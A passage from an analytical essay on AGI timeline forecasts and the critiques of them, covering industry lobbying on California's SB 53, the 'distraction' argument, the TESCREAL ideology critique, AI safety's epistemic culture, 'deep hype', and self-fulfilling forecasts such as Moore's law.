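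The Decoder described Anthropic as the only major AI company to back SB 53 openly, and mentioned reports that OpenAI had put legal pressure on the bill's supporters. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, urged Newsom not to pass regulations that might drive start-ups out of California. AiNews reported that the letter did not name the bill, but Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, said it was full of misleading claims about SB 53.

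New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which its governor signed in December 2025. By then a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had announced that it would spend money to keep the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, out of Congress. The companies also disagreed about whether federal law should override state laws (pre-emption). In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state rules. Anthropic said it too would prefer a single national standard, but it opposed a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years without putting anything in their place. The Senate removed that proposal by 99 votes to 1.

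Two other California bills from 2025 had more of the features that Stigler described. SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, giving certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. That protection is worth most to companies that have many customers and can afford certification. Lobbying for SB 813 by a large developer would fit Sacks's theory better than Anthropic's support for SB 53 does. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state, so its direct costs would have fallen on the auditors.

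Altman's licence proposal fits the theory that warnings are a way to shut out small rivals, but OpenAI's later opposition to an actual bill in California does not. Anthropic did support regulation, but with exemptions for start-ups, the rivals it is supposedly trying to shut out. Sacks could answer that the thresholds for exemption tend to fall, that start-ups grow past them, and that a small transparency law prepares the way for a licensing agency. He may be right, but this is a prediction about future laws, and the laws Anthropic has backed so far do little to exclude anyone.

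Whittaker's side of the argument is stronger. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk and contains little about surveillance, discrimination or wages. Anthropic had been publishing its own safety policy since 2023, so the law required something close to what it already did. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require their existing practices, because this spares them new costs and forces competitors to meet the same standard. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a worldwide system for pausing frontier AI development, provided that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. Daily Sabah reported that few people expect anyone to meet that condition soon.

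Most of the 17 AI policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 also worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hurt competitors, and one of them said developers were not yet trying to do so because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully, a reason that no longer holds. Most of the 17 did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. With so few interviews, these counts are only a rough guide to expert opinion.

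### The Distraction Argument

A *Nature* editorial of June 2023 told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in words that *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply, quotes. Many critics have said something similar without setting out how the distraction is supposed to happen. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed their reasoning, which they call the Distraction Argument. One of the seven co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. His employer therefore has a stake in the argument's failing. The reconstruction has two premises:

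1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - (a) it increases hype and investment;
   - (b) technology executives dominate the public debate on AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
   - (c) AI companies frame the debate around future risks;
   - (d) political leaders aim their legislation at possible future AI.
2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

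If both premises are true, such talk distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues think neither premise has much support.

On (a), they accept that investment grew. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise, and they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. They add that some of the money could pay for work on present harms.

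On (b), they point out that academics, politicians and many others signed the best-known statement on extinction risk along with the executives. Executives also have influence in industries where nobody talks of extinction, and tobacco and energy companies used theirs to play down risks. They think warnings of extinction strengthen the case for regulating AI now.

Their case against (c) is the weakest. They say there is limited evidence that companies frame the debate around future risks, and mention that Google's chief executive called his company's inaccurate AI-generated images "unacceptable" in February 2024. An apology during a scandal is weak evidence of what a company normally tells legislators. By June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning publicly about AI systems that design their own successors, so (c) is easier to believe now than when the paper appeared.

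The authors also say that such framing would be risky, because frightened voters might demand more regulation of present AI too. Kahn reported that Gavin Baker, the investor who criticised Amodei on the podcast, similarly blamed him for feeding the public hostility that has led people to oppose new data centres around the United States. Amodei replied that the hostility came mainly from a lack of trust in the companies. If Baker is right, the warnings have drawn attention to the industry's present conduct rather than away from it.

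Swoboda and colleagues use Newsom as a counterexample to (d). In 2024 he signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, partly because it did not address the dangers of smaller models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples are now dated, since Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and Newsom signed SB 53 that September. But they show that legislators can deal with both kinds of risk in one session.

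The second premise assumes that attention to one danger takes attention away from another. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this. They cite search data showing that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew after existential risk became prominent in 2023, and they note that foundations kept funding groups that work on present harms. They concede that there may be some trade-offs, since removing bias from a training dataset, for example, might do nothing to prevent extinction.

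Their reconstruction is also more demanding than it needs to be. Premise 1 asserts all four effects, so it fails if any one is missing, but a critic needs only one. If talk about future AI led legislators to neglect present harms, that alone would be a distraction, whatever happened to investment. Loi and colleagues give another reason to expect distraction. People who multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by the number of future generations get a figure that outweighs any present harm, and if they act on it, they will always prioritize preventing extinction.

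### Do readers stop caring about present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one part of the argument in three online experiments. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the content would differ between groups.

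Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter. Not every experiment included all three questions. Headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower any rating of immediate harms, and all groups thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

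In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the large number of hypotheses they were testing. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. Together the experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people care much less about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about the effect of months of such coverage, because participants read the headlines once and answered straight away.

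The experiments also cannot show what happens in a legislature. A participant can give high ratings to both kinds of risk without trading one off against the other, but committees have limited time for hearings and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the result counts against distraction in individual readers but leaves open what happens to official agendas, funding and regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

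Evidence about agendas is more scattered. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the effective altruism movement, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. The foundation's fellowship programme also placed an adviser with Martin Heinrich, later one of four senators who led the US Senate's forums on AI policy. This shows that people worried about extinction gained access to Heinrich, but not that he neglected other issues as a result. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, so at least some legislators were alert to the danger.

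Wei and colleagues' interviews suggest that companies can distract legislators from present harms, such as surveillance, without warning them about extinction. The experts mentioned agenda-setting more often than any other form of influence, in 15 of 17 interviews, but the anti-regulation arguments they described were mainly about China and economic competition. One AI ethics researcher complained that attention to text and image generators let police and military uses of AI go unexamined.

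### Whom a forecast serves and whether it is true

In 1986 DuPont, the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons, came out in favour of international limits on them. The company was ahead of most rivals in developing substitutes, which it could sell at higher prices. The limits would serve DuPont, but scientists also knew from measurements over Antarctica, which did not depend on the company's motives, that the ozone layer was thinning.

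A forecast of superhuman AI by 2030 can help Anthropic lobby in Sacramento and still be correct. If every accusation in this debate were true, and Altman had asked for licences only to ruin his competitors, that would be a good reason to read his proposals carefully and to get forecasts from someone else, but it would not affect when such systems arrive.

The charge of distraction is more closely tied to dates, but it assumes a view about timing that it cannot itself support. A legislator who spends half her time on AI that could overpower humanity is probably wasting it if such AI is a century away. If it is three years away, half may be too little. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, recognised this when she told *El País* in 2024 that the focus on extinction draws attention away from more important things. Her complaint depends on her other claim, that the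 threat itself was "to say the least, very unlikely and speculative".

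## The charge that belief in imminent AGI is an ideology

Commercial motives cannot explain everyone who expects superhuman AI. A group of futurists was already discussing it on a mailing list in the 1990s, before companies were selling chatbots. In a 2024 paper in the online journal *First Monday*, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace today's pursuit of AGI to that group. They argue that seven overlapping movements drive this pursuit, and that all seven descend from eugenics, the project of improving humanity by controlling who has children.

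They call the seven movements the TESCREAL bundle, after their initials. They coined the word while Torres was editing a series on modern eugenics, according to *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Truthdig's transcript of an event with both of them. Torres used to be a longtermist (the L in TESCREAL) but came to think the movement was deeply harmful.

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, lists the materials that Gebru and Torres used: writings by leading figures, journalists' investigations of who funded whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. The movements, roughly as Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* describes them, are:

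- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds until they become "posthuman".
- **Extropianism:** a libertarian form of transhumanism, organised since 1988, whose followers want intelligence and order to grow without limit.
- **Singularitarianism:** self-improving AI will surpass humans and change the world too fast for anyone to comprehend, an event known as the Singularity.
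- **Cosmism:** humans will merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
- **Rationalism:** a community around the blog LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members try to reason better, and many have concluded that AI is the most important thing to work on.
- **Effective altruism:** people should use evidence and calculation to do the most good they can. The movement began with global poverty and later turned much of its attention to AI.
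- **Longtermism:** far more people could live in the future than are alive now, so our effects on the distant future matter more than almost anything else.

### Shared people, money and ideas

Many of the same people turn up in several movements. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were both active Extropians in the 1990s. Bostrom later co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and helped found longtermism. Ben Goertzel, who wrote a manifesto for Cosmism, also co-edited the first book on AGI, in 2007. Shane Legg, who had suggested the term "AGI" to Goertzel, co-founded DeepMind in 2010.

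The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's research institute. He also invested in DeepMind, whose founders had approached him after a conference on the Singularity. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Of the first $704 million that Anthropic raised, $500 million came from companies owned by Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist whose cryptocurrency exchange later collapsed in fraud.

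This is good evidence that members of these movements helped start the leading AI companies, but it explains less about who funds them now. Microsoft had reportedly invested $10 billion in OpenAI by 2023, and Anthropic raised $81 billion in its share sale. Most of the buyers of those shares presumably wanted a return and did not know of the Extropians.

The movements also share a story about the future in which AGI brings either paradise, by ending illness and scarcity, or apocalypse, by killing everyone. Bostrom warned in 2014 that doom was the "default outcome" if AGI did not share human values, but he still thought people should build an AGI that did. Gebru and Torres compare this story to religious beliefs about the end of the world.

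Gebru and Torres trace transhumanism to eugenics mainly through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Earlier eugenicists wanted the state to decide who could have children, and California forcibly sterilised people under that policy until 1979. Gebru and Torres describe transhumanism as a second wave of eugenics, in which parents and individuals choose the improvements for themselves. Torres's later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, adds nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as another ancestor.

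Besides intellectual ancestry, Gebru and Torres cite messages from 1996 in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence. They also cite Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, who described a scoring system that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested on people. Under that system, a candidate with an IQ of 100 lost points, and people who worked on AI scored higher than people who worked on poverty. These documents are better support for the claim that eugenic attitudes survived than anything about Huxley.

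### What the paper says about values and about dates

In their abstract on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres trace "the normative framework that motivates much of this goal" to eugenics. A normative framework is a set of views about what is good and what people ought to do. It can include the claim that we should build minds greater than our own, but not the forecast that somebody will have built one by 2030.

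Gebru and Torres offer no date or probability of their own, but their paper includes other people's predictions. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted the Singularity for 2045, and Yudkowsky once predicted it for 2025. Sam Altman promised "unlimited intelligence and energy before the decade is out". Gebru and Torres clearly doubt such promises. They point out that earlier attempts to build AGI failed, and that grand claims in the field's first decades led to "AI winters", when funding dried up. This history is a reason for caution, though a limited one, because most of the failures happened on computers millions of times weaker than today's.

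They conclude that researchers should give up on AGI and build "well-defined, well-scoped systems". Engineers test a product against the job it is meant to do, and a system meant to do everything has no specific job to test it against. One of their examples is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise academic papers, solve maths problems and more. Meta took down the public demonstration after three days because users got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including crushed glass.

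This recommendation doesn't depend on the claims about eugenics, because a system without a defined task would be just as hard to test whatever the founders of AI companies believed about eugenics or immortality. It also doesn't depend on AGI being far away. Anyone who thinks such a system can't be tested for safety should be more worried if it is due in three years than if it is due in a hundred.

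*Whose Safety?* (2026) takes the argument about values further. It argues that the threat of apocalypse makes members of the bundle want to build AGI first, rather than deterring them from building it. It also argues that the "humanity" they hope to save leaves out Black and other marginalised people, for whom racism is already a catastrophe. If this is right, the AI safety movement has too narrow an idea of what counts as a catastrophe, though its forecasts might still be accurate.

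Longtermism seems an unlikely source of the belief that AGI is imminent. Bostrom estimated that the universe within our reach could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people. By the multiplication that Loi and colleagues described, lowering the risk of extinction by even one part in a billion billion would then be worth 10⁴⁰ lives. A longtermist who accepts this arithmetic has a reason to work on AI even if AGI is very unlikely this century, and so has less need than other people to believe that it is close.

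Transhumanism is a better candidate, since someone who hopes that AGI will cure ageing obviously wants it to arrive in their lifetime. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who both had ties to institutes in the bundle, looked for this bias in 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They found no tendency for forecasters to place it just before their own expected deaths. But more than a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years away, although they were made in different decades. That looks more like habit than a response to evidence, and it would be a reason to distrust such forecasts whatever the forecaster's philosophy.

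### Three ways for a belief to be ideological

In ordinary speech an ideology is a set of political ideas, and the word need not be an insult. Gebru and Torres use it critically, as Marx did. In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), the philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguished three kinds of reason that critics give for calling a belief ideological: its holders have no good grounds for it, it serves the interests of a powerful group, or its origin is objectionable.

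The divine right of kings is open to all three complaints. Nobody had good evidence that God had chosen the Stuarts to rule. The doctrine discouraged their subjects from resisting them. And one of its main authors was James VI of Scotland, a Stuart king. Only the complaint about evidence directly concerns whether the doctrine is true, since the other two would apply even if God had chosen the Stuarts.

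Many of Gebru and Torres's claims are about companies' interests. They say that companies use the language of safety to avoid answering for harm they have already done, such as the distress of Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of sexual abuse for as little as $1.32 an hour. They also cite the chief technology officer of Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, who reported that investors had walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made his company obsolete, although the big companies' models handled those languages badly. This shows that a false belief about existing products did damage, but it has little bearing on what OpenAI will be able to build by 2030.

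The family tree, the mailing list and the early donations concern the belief's origin, and may explain why certain people took up AGI before it was fashionable. A belief's origin can also remove the support for it without showing that it is false, which philosophers call an undercutting defeater, but only if the origin is somehow linked to how people now judge the evidence.

Only a few of the critics' claims bear on whether the belief is justified. One is that past attempts have failed, and another is that nobody has defined AGI. A third concerns intelligence itself. Gebru and Torres trace the movements' "obsession with IQ" to eugenicists who treated intelligence as a single quantity that some people have more of. If intelligence is not a single quantity, "more intelligent than any human" has no clear meaning. Leonard Dung's argument avoids this difficulty because his premise requires only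 AI that beats people at particular tasks, such as hacking or military strategy.

Geuss also describes errors that typically make an ideology unwarranted, and two of them fit some talk about AGI well. One is to treat a human decision as a fact of nature, as an executive does when he calls AGI inevitable while raising the money to build it. The other is to mistake one group's interest for everybody's, as OpenAI may do when it promises to benefit "all of humanity". A forecaster can avoid both errors by saying that AGI will probably arrive by 2030 *if* companies keep spending at the present rate, and adding that she wishes they would stop.

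The Harvard philosopher Tommie Shelby, who uses the concept of ideology to analyse racism, counts a belief as ideological only if it misrepresents social reality and thereby helps to sustain injustice. A shameful origin is not enough to make a belief ideological. By this standard, critics have to show that the expectation of imminent AGI is unwarranted before they call it an ideology, so they cannot use the label as evidence that it is unwarranted. Similarly, critics who use Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype", for criticism that repeats inflated claims about a technology, first have to show that the claims are inflated.

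### Objections to the bundle

The best-known reply to Torres is *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk by Ozy Brennan, a blogger from the rationalist and effective altruist communities that Torres criticises. Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the seven views as if they held them all. Many effective altruists accept the arguments about dangerous AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman or colonising space. Gebru and Torres group Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who says that people who delay it are responsible for the deaths of those whom AI could have saved.

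People in the bundle also disagree about dates. The economist Robin Hanson, another Extropian of the 1990s, has argued with Yudkowsky for years and expects human-level AI to take much longer. Ajeya Cotra, whose projection of computing power Dung used, changed her forecast while working at Open Philanthropy, whose philosophy stayed the same. In 2020 she gave even odds of transformative AI by about 2050. In 2022 she changed the date to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to count as transformative.

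Torres has an answer to the point about Yudkowsky and Andreessen. In a remark that DAIR quotes, Torres says that people who want to stop AI and people who want to speed it up picture nearly the same future and disagree mainly about how risky it is to get there. Brennan partly agrees that outsiders can see assumptions in Silicon Valley that insiders miss, just as a medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats arguing would notice that both took voting for granted. One assumption Brennan lists is that the future will get very strange very quickly. If everyone in the conversation shares that assumption about timing, they are unlikely to test it.

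The argument from ancestry is weaker. Modern statistics also has roots in eugenics, and people don't reject drug trial results for that reason. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, introduced the statistical ideas of correlation and regression, and Ronald Fisher, a committed eugenicist, worked out much of the theory behind modern experiments. Transhumanism has also had ties to the left. The sociologist James Hughes, who once ran the World Transhumanist Association, and Eli Sennesh objected in 2023 that the bundle leaves out a long tradition of left-wing futurism.

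Some people have expected AGI soon without belonging to any of the movements. In 1965, long before the Extropian movement began, the economist Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, which proved badly wrong. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to make modern neural networks possible, said he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He had changed his mind because of recent language models.

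Gebru and Torres accept that many researchers do not hold these views or notice how close they are to people who do. They say the ideologies still drive the race to build AGI, and Torres writes in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that little of what is happening in AI makes sense without them. This is possible because people often pick up assumptions without knowing where they came from. But the claim becomes very hard to test if people who believe AGI is imminent are counted as members when they know the movements and as unwitting followers when they don't. Hinton gave a reason for changing his forecast, and anyone who thinks an ideology changed it should explain what was wrong with that reason.

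Brennan argues persuasively that the quarrel over priorities is about facts, because someone who thinks AI might kill everyone in thirty years will worry about AI, and someone who does not will worry more about the climate. But Brennan contradicts this at the end of the essay by saying that the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like. The first explanation fits timelines better, because two people can want the same utopia and still disagree by fifty years about when AGI will arrive.

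### How the AI safety community checks its beliefs

The habits of the people a forecaster works with in 2026 are a better guide to whether she weighs evidence well than Galton's views, which have little bearing on it. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied those habits in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the same special issue of *First Monday* as Gebru and Torres's paper. An "epistemic culture" is the practices through which a field produces knowledge and decides what to accept.

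Ahmed and colleagues describe how effective altruism, AI safety, and the study of existential risk brought several communities together. They examine four ways the resulting community develops and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Their main finding is that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other.

This could make forecasts less reliable even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose a student reads LessWrong and asks 80,000 Hours, effective altruism's career service, what work to do. It lists AI safety research among its top recommendations. She gets a grant from Open Philanthropy, and two years later she says in a survey that AGI will probably arrive by 2030. A hundred colleagues with similar histories give the same answer. If they all got the date from the same two or three reports, their agreement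 adds little evidence beyond those reports. Students who found the arguments unconvincing went into other work, so the survey misses them.

Publishing outside the universities adds to the problem. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who worry about existential risk avoided some of academia's faults by building their own institutions, but perhaps lost some of its strengths too. One strength they may have lost is anonymous peer review, which puts a paper in front of readers who may not share its assumptions, whereas comments on a forum post come mostly from people who chose to visit the forum.

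Ahmed and colleagues deliberately do not examine parallel communities, so their study cannot show whether AI safety checks its beliefs any worse than other fields do. The critics of AGI also cite one another and publish in the same places. Some of the practices in the study can correct errors as well as spread them. For example, a dated forecast can be publicly proven wrong, as Yudkowsky's forecast for 2025 was.

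In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views about when AGI will come and how dangerous it will be. One of the two first prizes, worth $50,000, went to Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish. They argued that people who expected AGI within thirty years would save less and borrow more, whether they thought it would make them rich or kill them, and that this would push up real interest rates. Rates were low, so bond investors evidently did not expect AGI that soon.

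## Forecasts that attract money and shape what happens

Bond investors showed little sign of expecting AGI, but other investors were funding attempts to build it. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion for AGI research in a round led by the Japanese firm SoftBank. It was then the largest funding round by a private technology start-up, as Belsunces Gonçalves notes in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). By funding this research, the investors may have made the forecast they were acting on more likely to come true.

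Scholars in science and technology studies, who examine how societies and technologies shape each other, treat a forecast as an act with effects, much like a promise. One branch of the field, the sociology of expectations, studies forecasts. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) argue that expectations keep a venture going while it still needs investment but has no useful product.

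In the 1990s, Harro van Lente described how a promise can become a requirement for a whole field. A laboratory, for example, promises that a new material will make batteries cheaper. A funding agency believes it and pays for research. Rival laboratories apply for the same money so as not to fall behind, and the agency writes the promised price into its targets. Everyone in the field then has to deliver what the first laboratory promised. Van Lente later co-wrote *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), an editorial on research into such expectations. A promise that brings in money, talent and legitimacy becomes easier to keep, but often it still isn't kept. The Expectations Network, a group of researchers founded in 2002, observes that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to the eventual outcome.

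A related idea is Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim's *sociotechnical imaginary*, a shared vision of a desirable future that institutions sustain and act out in public, and that people expect science and technology to deliver. In 2009 Jasanoff and Kim compared nuclear power in the United States, where officials presented themselves as containing a dangerous technology, with nuclear power in South Korea, where officials presented it as the way to build up the nation. An imaginary includes a view of how people ought to live, so they can easily hold on to it after a forecast misses its date.

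### Promises too distant to check

Most hype fades once customers try the product and find out what it does. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI benefits from a longer-lasting kind, *deep hype*, which promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time. Such promises are "nearly impossible to verify in the present", so they can keep attracting money without disappointing anyone.

The paper is based on statements by AI executives, investors and writers, though it gives no rule for choosing them. Belsunces Gonçalves finds nine areas of uncertainty in these statements. Four concern AGI itself: what the term means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

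The meaning of AGI is uncertain. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to count AGI as achieved once AI could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about that much profit in 2024, mostly from advertising.

The dates can be just as vague. In September 2024 Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and added that it might take longer. Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and five thousand is June 2038. The next month Dario Amodei wrote that what he calls powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or could take much longer, so no outcome in 2026 could prove him wrong.

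Nobody can verify any forecast before its date, including tomorrow's weather. The complaint that AGI forecasts can't yet be verified therefore matters only if nothing that happens in the meantime can count for or against them, and for several of them something can. In 2011 Shane Legg of DeepMind gave even odds of AGI by 2028. If 2028 ends without it, a sceptic who gave AGI by then a 5% chance will have assigned the actual outcome a probability of 95%, almost twice Legg's 50%. That would be some evidence against Legg's view, but it wouldn't refute it.

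OpenAI has set dates that are easier to check. In October 2025 Altman announced two goals: an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Outsiders can fairly dispute whether that counts as an intern. There will be a similar dispute in March 2028, but a system that still needs people to choose its projects and step in partway through would plainly miss the second goal.

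So "deep hype" is a good description of promises like Demis Hassabis of DeepMind saying that humanity could "colonize the galaxy" with AGI's help, but not of a target eighteen months away.

Belsunces Gonçalves also suggests that executives' changing timelines often reflect funding cycles, but does not compare the dates of forecasts and funding rounds. The comparison would be hard to interpret for OpenAI, which has raised money so often that almost anything Altman says falls within a few months of a round. Legg is a counterexample. In 2023, after Google had bought DeepMind and ChatGPT had set off a boom, he was still giving the same odds for 2028.

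### Reading the essays of Altman and Amodei

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, looks closely at the two essays from autumn 2024 in which these forecasts appeared, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. The method is critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how a text's wording, framing and omissions support the authority of the person who wrote it. Barkett finds four rhetorical moves in both essays:

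- *Self-exemption:* the author disowns the role of prophet and then takes it on. Amodei says he dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. He goes on to predict that AI could double the human lifespan and cure most mental illness.
- *Teleological naturalization:* the author presents AGI as the next stage of history, so that it no longer looks like something companies chose to build. Altman moves from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the "Intelligence Age", and sums up decades of disputed research in three words, "deep learning worked".
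- *Qualified acknowledgment:* the author admits a risk and immediately offers reassurance. Altman grants that jobs will change, then points out that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.
- *Implicit indispensability:* the author describes a future that depends on companies like his own, without advertising the company. Amodei's essay, about ten times as long as Altman's, mentions Anthropic twice.

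The two companies compete and have reason to sound different, but their leaders make the same moves. Barkett therefore concludes that the moves come partly from the companies' shared position of building a powerful technology with little regulation and much public scrutiny.

Two essays cannot establish that. Altman and Amodei worked together at OpenAI for years, and Amodei published a few weeks after Altman, so shared habits or imitation might explain much of the similarity. Barkett concedes that imitation and market pressure may play a part. A better test would include an essay on AGI by someone who doesn't run a company, such as a retired professor. If that writer also made the first three moves, the moves would have little to do with being a chief executive. The evidence that Altman makes the first move is also thin. Barkett cites only a sentence in which Altman admits that AI will bring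 serious challenges, which is an example of the third move.

Barkett examines how the essays claim authority, not whether their projections are accurate, and says explicitly that the point is not that Altman and Amodei are wrong. The paper also doesn't examine whether readers believed the essays, so it can't show that the essays brought in any money, which is the effect that matters for timelines.

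Other critics have judged warnings of extinction by a standard from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He held that a speaker who wants real agreement, and not just to get his way, claims that what he says is true, that he means it, and that it is right by norms his listeners can accept. The critics reject the warnings on all three counts, arguing that intelligence cannot be built out of matter, that executives who call for regulation also lobby to weaken it, and that the warnings assume Western and utilitarian values. Only the first objection bears on timelines, and it does not affect Leonard Dung's argument, which requires only that machines outperform people at certain tasks.

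### How a forecast could bring AGI nearer

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. In his best-known example, depositors at a sound bank hear that it is about to fail, rush to withdraw their savings, and so cause it to fail. Belief is enough to start a bank run. It is not enough to build a machine, so a forecast of AGI could help to fulfil itself only in several steps:

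1. People who believe that AGI is near invest more than they otherwise would.
2. AI companies spend the extra money on computing power and staff.
3. With more computing power and staff, they reach AGI sooner.

Something like this happened with computer chips. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade, from about 64 to 65,000. He was right to within a factor of two, and in 1975 he revised the rate to a doubling every two years. Mollick (2006) describes how chip companies eventually built their production schedules around "Moore's law". Intel could not keep up the pace alone, because it relied on other companies for materials and machinery. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) reports that Moore and his associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and set up national and international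 roadmaps to direct the pace of innovation. A supplier who expected the next generation of chips in two years had a reason to have its equipment ready by then. Van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes Moore as saying that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

Moore's forecast was only part of the reason chips improved as he predicted. Moore said of his 1975 prediction that he didn't think anybody was planning their business around it. If so, chips had already improved about five-hundredfold in ten years without much help from the forecast. Moore's law also looks more accurate than it was because people kept revising it. Mollick calculated that the density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, whereas in popular versions of the law, performance doubled every 18 months. Moore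 had also left the chips of 1965 to 1968 off his graph because they fell short of what factories could produce.

Physical limits constrained the industry as well. Chris Mack, a specialist in printing circuits on chips, explains in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (2015) that by the early 2000s transistors had become so small that current leaked through them even when they were off. Shrinking them further no longer made them both faster and more efficient. The industry had hoped to print chips with extreme ultraviolet light as early as 2004 and put that date in its roadmaps, but mass production began only around 2019.

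### What the money buys

AI companies and their suppliers now spend far more than the chip industry did in Moore's day. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025 on data centres, chips and other long-lasting equipment. After the first quarter of 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, 77% more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Amazon then raised its plan to about $220 billion, Fortune reported in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*.

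It is unclear how much of this spending depends on forecasts of AGI. All four companies already have large businesses that use the equipment, and three rent computing power to others. Their shareholders do not always welcome more spending. SiliconANGLE reported Alphabet's increase, to between $195 billion and $205 billion, under the headline *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*. Forecasts probably matter more to OpenAI, which raised its $40 billion expressly for AGI.

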